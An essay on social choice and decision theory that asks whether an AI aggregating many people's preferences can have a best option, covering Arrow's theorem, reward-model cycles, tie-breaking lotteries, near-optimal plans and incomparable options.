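Two of the three residents prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. An agent that follows the majority can compare every pair of options, but it has no best option, because whatever it picks, two of the three residents would prefer something else.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options, including majority voting, can meet all five of the following conditions. The method must accept any combination of individual rankings. It must always return a complete group ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. The group's order for any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, which is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Finally,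 there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

Real voting methods usually break the independence condition. In the Borda count, each voter's top choice gets the most points, the next gets one fewer, and so on. The *Social Choice Theory* entry gives an example with fifteen voters and four options, in which option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter, who still prefers x to z, then moves x up to first place and z down to last, and x wins by 52 to 51. The Borda count always produces a winner, so an agent using it has a best option, but which option is best can depend on how people rank alternatives that are not in contention.

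Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds if we replace rankings with utilities that we can't compare between people. If we can compare them, the impossibility disappears. Suppose the first resident gives the park, library and pool 10, 9 and 0, the second gives them 0, 10 and 5, and the third gives them 4, 0 and 10. These numbers fit the rankings above, and if they share a common scale, the library wins with 19 points to 15 for the pool and 14 for the park. The first resident hardly minds whether she gets the park or the library, which the majority vote couldn't take into account. So Hagen's best option reappears if we can make the comparisons Arrow thought meaningless.

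Cycles may also be less common than the theorem suggests. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more frequent with more voters and options. But the *Social Choice Theory* entry cites research in which even small systematic departures from that assumption make them much rarer. Cycles can't occur at all if the options lie along a single dimension, such as a tax rate, and each person likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite rate then beats every other.

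The answers a language model could give to a question usually can't be ordered so neatly. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge which of two answers is better, and the developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, which assigns each answer a number. The language model then learns to give answers with high numbers. Because numbers have a fixed order, the reward model can't represent any cycle in people's judgements.

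Liu, Long and colleagues proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that, under their assumptions about how people's rankings randomly vary, cycles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. More answers contain more trios that could form a cycle. If three people rank answers completely at random, any given trio has a 1-in-18 chance of forming one. Ninety answers make up thirty separate trios, so the chance that at least one forms a cycle is 1 − (17/18)³⁰, or about 82%. But people don't judge answers at random, and a cycle among mediocre answers is harmless if one good answer beats them all.

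When no answer beats all the others, a lottery over the answers can still tie with each of them on average. Suppose an agent picks the park, the library or the pool with equal probability, and a rival proposes the park. If the lottery picks the park, the two tie. If it picks the library, it loses by two votes to one, and if it picks the pool, it wins by the same margin. These results average out to a tie, and by symmetry the lottery also ties with the library and the pool. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 paper by Munos and colleagues, proposed training language models to find lotteries of this kind. Liu and colleagues showed that such a model will keep mixing its answers unless one of them has majority support against every other.

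The agent then has an option that nothing beats, so it can maximize again. But it needs to randomize to do so. An expected-utility maximizer never does, because a lottery's score is an average of the scores of its possible results and so can't exceed the best of them. Whichever result is drawn, two out of three residents will still prefer another.

Cycles also matter for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal Hagen expected the AI to follow when aggregating preferences. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, studied a similar problem, in which idealized advisers with good information rank options morally. If the advisers all converge on one ranking, no aggregation is needed. But if they might disagree in any way, and we keep Arrow's independence condition and treat the advisers alike, then Adler's axioms allow only one rule, which ranks one option above another only when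 the advisers are unanimous. This rule produces no cycles, but it leaves options unranked when the advisers disagree about them.

### When every option has a better one

In *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983), the philosopher John Pollock described a different way to end up without a best option. In his example, someone who will live for ever owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving. Whichever day they open it, they would have done better to wait, and never opening it would be worse than opening it on any day. The ranking of days is complete and has no cycles, but there is no best day.

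When there is no best option, an agent has to settle for less than it could have had. If opening the bottle on day n is worth n, then whichever day the agent picks, some later day is better by as much as you like. If it is worth 1 − 1/n, the agent can get within 0.01 of the limit of 1 by waiting until day 100, although day 101 would still be slightly better. In both cases the objective doesn't determine when to stop, so the agent must choose a stopping point itself, as Simon's house seller does by setting a threshold.

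Combining preferences can cause the problem, though Pollock's case doesn't show this because it has only one drinker. Suppose an agent is deciding how much of 100 litres of water to give a man whose utility is the number of litres he gets. A woman wants none of the water but thinks it unjust for him to take everything, so her utility is −50 if he gets all 100 litres and 0 otherwise. The sum of their utilities is 50 if he gets 100 litres, 99 if he gets 99, and 99.9 if he gets 99.9. It keeps rising as his share approaches 100 litres, so it has no maximum, even though he has a best option (100 litres) and she is equally happy with any smaller amount.

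The puzzle disappears if the agent can measure water only to the nearest millilitre, because 99.999 litres is then the best it can do. More generally, a finite set of options always has a top score. An infinite set also has one if it is closed and bounded and small changes in an option never make the score jump. Dividing a fixed stock among people whose utilities change smoothly meets both conditions. The physical limits that TRIZ-Ingenieur pointed out support Hagen on whether a maximum exists, because Pollock's wine example depends on having unlimited time.

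### Differing beliefs and discount rates

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees on the facts. When people disagree about them, even unanimous preferences can be a poor guide. The *Social Choice Theory* entry gives the example of two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. There may be no single estimate of the odds that would make the duel attractive to both.

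Options A, B and C illustrate what this does to a combined objective. Suppose the first person thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and the second thinks there is a 20% chance. They consider a bet in which the agent chooses A if it rains and C if it stays dry. By their own estimates, each expects 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 from the bet, so both prefer it to B, which gives them 6 each. But whether or not it rains, one of them gets 9 and the other gets 1, for a total of 10, while B gives them a total of 12. A planner who weights them equally and uses a single estimate of the chance of rain will therefore choose B, even though both people prefer the bet.

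Mongin proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) that the conflict is general. When people differ enough in both their beliefs and their utilities, a planner with one set of beliefs and one utility function who always respects unanimous preferences can do little except copy one person's preferences. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this because it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities.

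One response is to let each person's own beliefs count. *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (Critch, 2017) considers an agent that serves people with different beliefs and must choose a policy that no other policy improves on by everyone's own estimate. It shows that the agent's weights have to move towards whoever predicts events better. In the example, the weights start out equal. If it rains, the agent multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to rain. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4:1, and the agent chooses A. If it stays dry, the agent chooses C, so both people get the bet they wanted.

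Such an agent is still a maximizer, since it follows the policy with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities, each calculated from one person's beliefs. But its ranking of A, B and C now depends on the weather, even though the weather doesn't affect how much anyone likes the options. Someone who thinks the bet is foolish could prefer an agent that sticks to B, but would then have to explain to both people why the agent is overruling them.

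Differences in patience cause a related problem. A discount factor is the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. Suppose it is 0.9 for one person and 0.5 for another. A ministry that weights them equally can give each of them a benefit worth 10 now or 14 in a year. The immediate benefit scores 10 + 10 = 20 and the later one scores 14 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.5 = 19.6, so the ministry chooses the immediate one.

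If the same choice is five years away, the earlier benefit scores 10 × (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵), or about 6.2, today, and the later one scores 14 × (0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶), or about 7.7, so the ministry plans to wait. But if it starts again with equal weights when the fifth year arrives, it will face the original choice and take the immediate benefit. The ministry reverses its plan even though each person's own choices are consistent over time. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that under fairly general conditions a group whose members have different discount rates faces this inconsistency unless it follows a single member.

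The ministry can keep to its plan if it stops resetting the weights. But then the patient person counts about nineteen times as much as the impatient one by the fifth year, because 0.9⁵ is about nineteen times 0.5⁵, and the ministry has to remember when it started. Pitis (2023) drew this conclusion for artificial agents in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. "Non-Markovian" means that the reward depends on the past as well as on the present situation. So a designer can't represent everyone's preferences consistently with a single objective that depends only on the present.

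Neither case forces an agent to satisfice, because in both there is a best plan at the outset and the agent can carry it out. The cases do count against Hagen's picture of an agent that aggregates preferences once and then maximizes them unchanged.

### Agreement instead of aggregation

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that combining everyone's preferences is the wrong aim, because preferences leave out much of what people value and why, and because a utility function can't represent values that have no common measure. It proposes that each AI system instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, that the people it affects could agree on despite their different values.

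This challenges whether an agent should maximize a combined objective more than whether it could. The best reply on Hagen's behalf is that an agent must still choose among options that meet the agreed standards. Two budgets may both comply with every rule the public has accepted, yet one may be better for some people and worse for nobody. An agent that adopts the worse budget wastes something people wanted. It could instead treat the standards as limits and maximize within them. If it satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions when it does so, its objective will again be a weighted sum.

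Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the agreement matters more than what the agent maximizes within it. People with very different values may accept a rule that protects each of them long before they accept a set of weights. That seems right about politics, but rules that protect people can also leave an agent without a best option, as Sen showed with a story about the book *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

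In the story, a man called Lewd would most like the prudish Prude to read the book. Failing that, he would like to read it himself, and he likes it least if nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so. Suppose the agent has to respect each man's right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Lewd's right then makes "Lewd reads it" better than "nobody reads it", and Prude's right makes "nobody reads it" better than "Prude reads it". Yet both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". An agent that respects both their rights and their unanimous preferences again faces a cycle, which remains until somebody decides whether the rights or the unanimous preferences take priority.

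## Ties between equally good options

A rule for choosing between equally good options never lowers the agent's score, but it can determine who gets everything and who gets nothing. Hagen called tie-breaking a detail of how an optimizer works, which is right about the agent but can be badly wrong about the people the agent serves.

### What a tie-break does to the agent

Suppose a ministry's software gives two budgets 95 points and a third one 90. The software maximizes the score if it adopts either of the first two, and it can break the tie by tossing a coin, following alphabetical order or asking the minister without lowering the score. A satisficer with a threshold of 90 could also adopt the third budget.

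The tie-break can be a second objective. If the software always picks the greener of two tied budgets, it never accepts a lower main score to get a greener budget. The software could also be described as ranking budgets by score first and greenness second. Under that description the budgets are no longer tied, but the software is still a maximizer.

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, treat the ability to break ties by creating a new reason as a hallmark of agency, and argue that current AI lacks it. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone with equally strong reasons to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. After weighing every reason, this person can still create a new one by an act of will, for instance by letting a secret love of sequins count in favour of the trapeze.

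Their evidence comes from classifiers, systems that sort things such as photographs into categories. Many classifiers consist of several neural networks that vote on the answer. If the networks tie between "dog" and "cat", the system may choose the animal that was more common in its training data, or compare how confident the networks are. As a last resort, it may use the networks' index numbers or draw a random number. None of these methods involves willing a reason. But the first two don't choose between equally good answers, because they bring in evidence that the vote left out. Only an index number or a random draw works when nothing distinguishes the answers.

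A language model can write out a reason for preferring one of two equal candidates, so Swanepoel and Corks would need a further argument that writing a reason is different from willing one. Even if they are right about agency, their argument doesn't bear on the dispute between Hagen and SteveG. Whether a person picks the trapeze for its sequins or tosses a coin, no other option is better than the one they end up with. If the willed reason makes the trapeze more valuable, then the trapeze is the best option, and choosing it is ordinary maximizing.

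Willed reasons also look less attractive when an agent chooses for other people. In one of Swanepoel and Corks's examples, a hiring manager with two perfect candidates decides to treat one candidate's debate club membership as her reason for hiring them. Swanepoel and Corks concede that this may look arbitrary to an observer. The rejected candidate might well have preferred a coin toss.

### Dividing 100 units among three people

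Three people again share 100 units, but each person's utility is now the number of units they receive, and the agent weights everyone equally. Every division that uses all 100 units then scores 100. The 5,151 such divisions in whole units, from 100, 0 and 0 to 34, 33 and 33, all tie. The objective rules out only divisions that leave units unused, so the tie-break determines how much each person gets.

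If the agent raises the first person's weight by 1%, a full division scores 100 plus 0.01 for each unit that person gets. An equal split scores about 100.33, while giving the first person everything scores 101. Each unit adds slightly more to the score if it goes to the first person, however many they already have, so the highest-scoring division gives them all the units.

If utility is instead the natural logarithm of a person's share, an extra unit is worth about 1/x to someone who has x units, so it is worth twice as much to a person with 20 as to a person with 40. With equal weights, moving units from people with more to people with less raises total utility until everyone has the same share. With unequal weights, the best division is the one where the agent would value a small extra amount equally whoever received it. This means that w₁/x₁ = w₂/x₂ = w₃/x₃, so the shares are proportional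 to the weights.

| Utility | Best division with equal weights | Best division when the first weight is 1% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any that uses all 100 units | 100, 0, 0 |
| Logarithmic | 33.33 each | 33.55, 33.22, 33.22 |

Two divisions can't tie for best when the resource is perfectly divisible and each additional unit adds less to a person's utility than the one before. For example, splitting 100 units among three people as 40, 30, 30 or as 30, 40, 30 gives the same score under logarithmic utility, but the division halfway between them, 35, 35, 30, scores higher. The division halfway between any two tied divisions always scores higher than both, so neither of them can be best.

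If the units can't be split, there is a tie even with logarithmic utility, because one person has to get 34 units while the other two get 33 each. That tie is only over who gets one extra unit, but when the resource is a single kidney, the tie is over who gets the whole kidney.

Coarse scoring also produces ties. Suppose a committee scores 20 proposals and every whole number from 1 to 10 is equally likely for each. Two or more proposals will share the top score about 70% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 1,000, the chance falls to about 1%. An objective that stops rising at some level, like the capped paperclip utility, also produces ties, because all options that reach that level score the same.

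Designers often choose equal weights deliberately so that everyone counts the same. With linear utility, equal weights create exact ties, and the tie-break decides the distribution. If a designer instead estimated three people's weights from data, the weights would almost never match exactly, and one person would get everything.

### Ties that equal treatment forces

Suppose two friends are choosing between a comedy and a thriller, and each prefers a different one. They want a rule that doesn't favour either person or either film. If the rule picks the comedy, it must still pick the comedy when the friends swap preferences, because it can't matter who likes which film. But swapping the films' names produces the same new situation, and there a rule that doesn't favour either film must pick the thriller, so no rule can meet both requirements.

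Economists call equal treatment of people *anonymity* and equal treatment of options *neutrality*. *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* (Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers, 2025) adapts a theorem by Hervé Moulin to show when a rule can satisfy both and always return a group ranking without ties. This is possible only if every prime factor of the number of people is greater than the number of options. It is never possible with an even number of people, because 2 is a prime factor and there are at least two options. With 35 people (5 × 7), it is possible for up to four options.

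Three people and three options also fail the test. In the cycle over the park, the library and the pool, each option is one resident's first choice, another's second and another's third, so a rule could pick a winner only by its name.

Rules that name only a winner have slightly more freedom. Moulin showed that such a rule can treat all people equally and all options equally unless the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of people, where each divisor is greater than 1 and can be repeated. Such a rule exists for two people and three options, because three isn't a sum of twos. But suppose one person ranks the options a, b, c and the other ranks them b, a, c. Options a and b have identical support, so the rule can't choose either and has to pick c, which both people like least.

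The conflict disappears if the rule can return several winners, as Athanasoglou and colleagues note. But that result is a tie, and the friends still have to choose one film. They can draw lots, which gives both films the same chance. Otherwise, they need a biased rule, such as a casting vote, which favours a person, or keeping the current arrangement unless a majority wants to change it, which favours an option.

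The theorem shows that some combinations of preferences force a tie, but these combinations may be rare. If 100 voters each choose between two options at random, they split evenly about 8% of the time. With a million voters, the chance is less than 0.1%. An agent that serves a whole population may therefore see few tied votes in large elections, but it will see many ties between patients or applicants with equal claims.

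### A fixed order, a lottery and rotation

Suppose an agent makes 300 decisions, each giving one indivisible item to one of three people with equal claims. It could always favour the first person on a list, draw lots each time, or take turns. The last column of the table adds up the square roots of the number of items each person ends up with, so each extra item counts for less the more a person already has.

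| Rule | Items per person | Gap between most and fewest | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 300, 0, 0 | 300 | 17.3 |
| Lottery | 100 each on average | About 17 on average | About 29.97 on average |
| Rotation | 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 30 |

If an item is always worth the same to everyone, the three rules tie, because each hands out 300 items. But if items are worth less to people who already have some, the fixed order is far worse than the others. An agent that looked at one decision at a time, ignoring who had received earlier items, would see 300 ties and could break every one in favour of the same person. It would then fail to maximize its own objective over the whole series, even though no other option looked better to it at any single decision. Hagen's claim that tie-breaking is only a detail therefore holds only if the agent scores complete plans or keeps track of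 what people already have.

The lottery does almost as well as rotation here and doesn't require a record of past turns. Each person will usually receive between 84 and 116 items. Lotteries are also hard to corrupt. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) recounts the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the people on board should have drawn lots, because nothing else would have put them on an equal footing or guarded against "partiality and oppression".

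Rotation gives the most even result, but people who know when their turn is coming can exploit it by saving their largest request for that turn. It also equalizes the number of wins but not their value, so one person could win a parking permit while another wins a kidney. Anyone can check a fixed order, since the same tie always produces the same result. An agent could keep most of that advantage by drawing lots once, publishing the order and rotating from there.

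### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Diamond (1967) famously argued that a lottery can be *better* than either of the tied options, not just a permissible way to choose between them. He made the argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on the paper in which Harsanyi derived the weighted sum. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give a version with one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Most people would toss a coin, but a planner with Harsanyi's objective and equal weights has no reason to. If the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, giving it to either patient scores 1, and the toss also scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

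Changing the weights doesn't help. Any planner who ranks lotteries by expected utility and finds two outcomes equally good must find a toss between them just as good, because a lottery's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. Diamond therefore objects to the assumption that the planner uses expected utility at all.

If Diamond is right, the two direct awards were never tied for best, because the toss beats both. An agent that gave the kidney to the patient whose name came first in the alphabet would have maximized the wrong objective. But this doesn't make the agent a satisficer, since some objectives favour the toss. One is the product of the patients' expected utilities, which is 1 × 0 = 0 for a direct award and ½ × ½ = ¼ for a fair toss, more than for any biased toss. Epstein and Segal replaced Harsanyi's assumption with axioms that include a preference for randomizing when people's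 interests conflict and the options are otherwise equally good. They proved that the planner's objective must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. The product is a simple example.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for society should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality than people who act for themselves. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), Sen answered that he did not think a higher standard meant accepting the disputed independence axiom. Under this axiom, a planner who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

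Harsanyi also asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than the natural one that gives people their genes and life histories. On this view, alphabetical order might be fair enough, since a surname is an accident of birth. Alphabetical order is tolerable for allocating a single kidney, but over 300 decisions it amounts to the fixed order in the table, because the same accident decides every case.

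A more troublesome objection is that the planner would never stop tossing. After the first patient wins the toss, there are still two patients with equal needs and one kidney, so the reasons for tossing the coin seem to apply again. Epstein and Segal answer that the first toss changes the situation, because the second patient has already had a fair chance. Their planner still takes into account what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Before the first toss, a plan to toss again whenever the first patient wins gives that patient a ¼ chance of the kidney and the second patient a ¾ chance. The product of these chances is 3/16, which is less than the ¼ (½ × ½) from keeping to the first result, so the planner stops. Like the ministry with patient and impatient citizens, the planner has to remember what has already happened to follow its own plan.

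Another response is to keep expected utility but describe the outcomes differently. The philosopher John Broome suggested that if a lottery is fairer, "the first patient gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "the first patient gets the kidney without one" are different outcomes and can have different utilities. Suppose the patient who misses out loses 0.1 units of utility if there was no draw. A direct award then scores 0.9 and the coin toss scores 1, so an agent that maximizes Harsanyi's weighted sum will toss the coin.

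I think this is the best reply available to Hagen, but somebody has to decide how much unfairness counts against an outcome. If it subtracts 0.1, the agent would toss the coin even if one patient stood to gain 1.1 from the kidney and the other only 1, provided that the loser minded a direct award just as much. The toss would score 1.05, and giving the kidney to the patient who benefits more would score 1. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that there is some truth in Broome's reply, but point out that it doesn't by itself establish how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether anyone can do so without contradiction.

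*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) proposes a planner who draws one person at random and carries out that person's favourite policy. In Diamond's example, this gives each patient an even chance. But a planner who always chose this way would miss good compromises. Suppose two people's utilities are (9, 1) under option A, (6, 6) under B and (1, 9) under C. The planner would pick A or C with equal probability, giving each person an expected utility of 5, although B would give them both 6 for certain.

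### Near-ties

Exact ties are rare in some settings, but near-ties are common in many of them. Under logarithmic utility, the agent ranks divisions by the geometric mean of the shares, which for three people is the cube root of their product. An equal split of 100 units has a geometric mean of 33.33. A split of 40, 30 and 30 has a geometric mean of about 33.02, which is less than 1% lower. The agent therefore ranks the unequal split about as high as giving everyone 33.02 units and throwing away the remaining 0.94.

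Of the 5,151 whole-unit divisions, 123 have a geometric mean within 1% of the equal split's. Among these, one person's share can be anything from 27 to 40. So although logarithmic utility removes the tie, an agent that ignores differences of 1% still has considerable power over what each person gets.

An agent that accepts any division in this set is a satisficer whose threshold is 99% of the best score. Unlike Simon's house seller, it has to know the best score, or at least an upper limit on it, to tell which divisions are acceptable. It never loses more than 1% if it measures the margin from the best score. If it measured from its previous choice instead, it could lose 1% at every step and fall to about 60% of the best score after fifty steps.

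Energy planners use near-optimal sets deliberately. They compute the cheapest system that meets their technical and environmental requirements, then set a cost limit slightly above that minimum and search within that limit for plans that differ as much as possible. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) describes searching for the smallest and largest possible investment in each of seven quantities, which cover solar power, several kinds of wind power, two kinds of storage, and transmission lines. This takes fourteen searches for each cost limit.

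*Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) applies a 10% cost margin to systems for importing fuels and chemicals made with electricity. Its method finds the boundary of the near-optimal set and can then generate many alternative designs within seconds. The margin applies to each import pathway separately. If the cheapest design costs €100 million a year on one pathway and €120 million on another, a €130 million design on the second counts as near-optimal, although it costs 30% more than the cheapest design overall.

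Plans with similar total costs can affect people very differently. *G-ORACLE* (2026), which presents a faster way to explore near-optimal energy systems, cites work by Sasse and Trutnevyte that found trade-offs between cost and regional fairness among near-optimal plans. A planner who took the cheapest plan would settle those trade-offs without considering them. A planner who pays 5% more for a fairer plan is satisficing on cost, but if they choose the fairest plan within the cost limit, they are maximizing fairness subject to a constraint.

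The shape of these sets can also make agreement easier. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) uses a linear model, in which any mixture of two workable plans is also workable. If one group favours a plan that costs 4% more than the minimum and another favours one that costs 8% more, both groups can consider the plan halfway between them, which costs 6% more. Indivisible choices, such as which of two dams to build, don't allow this kind of mixing.

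## Options that cannot be ranked against each other

Two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Incomparability threatens Hagen's argument more than a tie does, because an agent whose top options are incomparable may have no best option, rather than several tied ones. If some people's wants are orthogonal, as SteveG believed, we should expect incomparability.

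### The small-improvement test

Suppose an agent ranks options only by unanimity, so that one option is better than another only if it dominates the other. Of the earlier options A (9, 1) and C (1, 9), neither is better by this standard. To test whether they are equal, let A+ be (9.1, 1), which is better than A because the first person gains and the second loses nothing. If A and C were equal, anything better than A would also be better than C. But A+ isn't better than C, since the second person would still get 1 instead of 9. So A and C are incomparable.

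An agent that adds up utilities with equal weights instead gives A and C 10 points each and A+ 10.1, so it prefers A+ to both.

Philosophers apply the same test to a single person's preferences. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) describes someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may well not create a preference, whereas adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his elderly mother. The student would still be torn if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a "preferential gap", and Wang calls it "incommensurability".

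Some rules leave wider gaps in the ranking than others. Under unanimity, no gain for the first person can make up for a loss to the second, so even (1,000, 1) is unranked against (1, 9). A less extreme planner might think that neither person should count for more than 1.25 times as much as the other, without having a view on the exact weights. This planner ranks one option above another only if it has a higher weighted sum under every weighting from 4:5 to 5:4. A+ and C are still unranked, because A+ wins by 49.5 to 41 at 5:4 but loses by 41.4 to 49 at 4:5. If A+ gave the first person a utility above 11, it would beat C under every permitted weighting.

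### Best options and maximal options

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) distinguishes best options from maximal ones. A best option is at least as good as every other available option, while a maximal option is one that no other available option beats. The two are the same if the ranking is complete, but if some options cannot be ranked against each other, an option can be maximal without being best, as the table shows. The table includes the compromise option B, which gives both people 6.

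| Available options | Best by unanimity | Maximal by unanimity | Best with weights from 4:5 to 5:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A, A+, C | None | A+, C | None |
| A, A+, B, C | None | A+, B, C | B |

The bottom row partly supports Hagen. The planner with a range of weights can't compare A+ with C, but B scores 54 at both ends of the range and beats them both. So an agent can have a best option without exact weights. Being unable to compare two options matters only when both are at the top.

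Any finite list of options has at least one maximal option if the ranking has no cycles. Suppose you start with any option and keep moving to one that beats it. Without cycles, you never return to an option you have left, so you must eventually reach one that nothing beats.

An agent often can't wait for a complete ranking before it chooses. Sen calls this "decisional inescapability": people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. In an old philosophical story, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it has no reason to prefer either. Even if the donkey can't compare the haystacks, starving is worse than eating from either, so it should eat from one of them.

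An agent that picks any maximal option is not a satisficer. It has no threshold, and it never takes an option that it ranks below another available one. Offered A, A+ and C, it will never choose A, but a satisficer that only required somebody to have a utility of 9 could. However, the agent has no single score to maximize, so it isn't quite the optimizer Hagen had in mind either. Some people define a maximizer as an agent that takes an option at least as good as all the others, and some as an agent that takes an option no other beats. The two definitions agree only when the ranking is complete, and this agent always meets the second but not always the first.

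SteveG could therefore be right that an agent serving billions of people has no best option, but wrong that it has to settle for one that is good enough. A maximal option can still leave some people with nothing. If three people share 100 units and each wants as many as possible, every division that wastes nothing is maximal by unanimity, including one that gives everything to one person. A satisficer with a threshold of 20 units each would rule out that division.

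### A set of utility functions

Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) examines utility when an agent's ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked. A single function can still agree with every preference the agent has. For example, the equal-weight sum gives A+ a higher score than A, which matches the unanimity ranking. But it also gives A+ a higher score than C, and unanimity doesn't rank those two, so we can't tell from the scores which pairs are unranked.

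As Danan and colleagues explain, Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells (1998) and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) showed that an agent that satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, except completeness, ranks lotteries by a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the lotteries are incomparable. The ranking is complete exactly when a single function can represent it.

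For the unanimity ranking, the set can consist of the two people's utility functions and mixtures of them. Both functions assign A+ at least as much utility as A, but they rank A+ and C differently. The same mathematics describes a divided public and a single person who feels torn. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whom Wang follows, compare the torn person to a jury whose members each hold one of the permissible rankings.

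If the agent picks one function from its set that gives everyone a positive weight, maximizing it always leads to a maximal option, because an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody has a higher weighted sum. But this method can't reach every maximal option. No weights put the weak compromise D, worth 4 to each person, ahead of both A and C, even though D is maximal by unanimity among the three if the agent can't toss a coin. An agent that fixes its weights in advance therefore can't choose D.

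### Harsanyi's theorem without completeness

Harsanyi derived a single weighted sum by assuming that every person and the planner have complete rankings. Danan and colleagues dropped this assumption for both the people and the planner and examined what could still be derived.

Suppose each person's preferences are represented by a set of utility functions, and the planner must find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does. Given a technical condition on these sets, one can prove that the planner must rank lotteries by a set of weighted sums with no negative weights. Each sum uses one utility function from each person's set. The planner finds one lottery at least as good as another only when all the sums agree.

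If the people have complete rankings and only the planner has gaps, the planner's sums differ only in their weights, as with the planner whose weights range from 4:5 to 5:4. A planner who permits all non-negative weights ranks one option above another only when everyone agrees, and one who permits a single pair of weights has the objective Harsanyi described. The theorem is compatible with all of these planners, so it doesn't determine how many gaps a planner should have.

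The planner may also have a complete ranking when the people don't. Suppose a resident can't say whether a garden would be better for her than a car park, and so has one utility function that favours the garden and another that favours the car park. A planner can build its weighted sum from the first function alone. This respects every preference she has, but it decides something she left open. Hagen's single objective is therefore possible even if people's own wants are orthogonal, as long as someone is willing to settle the comparisons they left open.

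The weight a person receives may depend on which of their utility functions the planner uses. In one of the paper's examples, the second person has a quarter of the weight in a sum that uses one of their utility functions, and three quarters in a sum that uses another. No single range of weights could describe such a planner.

Harsanyi's original condition applies only when everyone is indifferent between two lotteries. People with gaps in their preferences are seldom exactly indifferent, so the condition seldom applies to them and is much weaker. Danan and colleagues prove that the planner may then add one of a person's utility functions while subtracting another. In their example, two people are never both indifferent between different lotteries, so any planner would satisfy the condition. The stronger requirement rules out this subtraction.

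### The money pump

If a capable agent had to eliminate the gaps in its ranking, incomparability would be only a temporary defect. The best-known argument that it must do so is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although together they make it worse off. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such arguments to defend all the axioms of expected utility. In the book's opening example, a job candidate's preferences among three contracts form a cycle. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the candidate prefers, and after three swaps the candidate has the original contract back and has lost $60.

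A similar trick, which Thornley traces to Ruth Chang, exploits gaps in an agent's ranking. Suppose an agent that ranks by unanimity has A+, which is (9.1, 1). Someone offers to swap it for C, which is (1, 9). C isn't worse, so the agent may accept. Someone then offers to swap C for A, which is (9, 1), and the agent may accept for the same reason. The first person has lost 0.1 and nobody has gained. A council could do this by replacing a garden with a clinic and later replacing the clinic with a slightly smaller garden.

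The losses can add up. If each round takes another 0.1 from the first person, the agent can go through eighty rounds and end up with (1.1, 1). It would refuse the next round, which would end at (1, 1), because C is better than (1, 1) by unanimity. If A and C were tied instead, the agent would prefer A+ to C and refuse the first swap.

Thornley points out that the job candidate in the dean's trick prefers each new contract and so has a reason to pay every time, whereas the agent with gaps has no reason to make either swap, though its preferences permit both. It can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. If it has swapped A+ for C, it may keep C but won't then swap C for A.

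This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. The policy and the preferences would conflict only if every remaining option were worse than one the agent had turned down. An agent that foresaw this would not have turned that option down.

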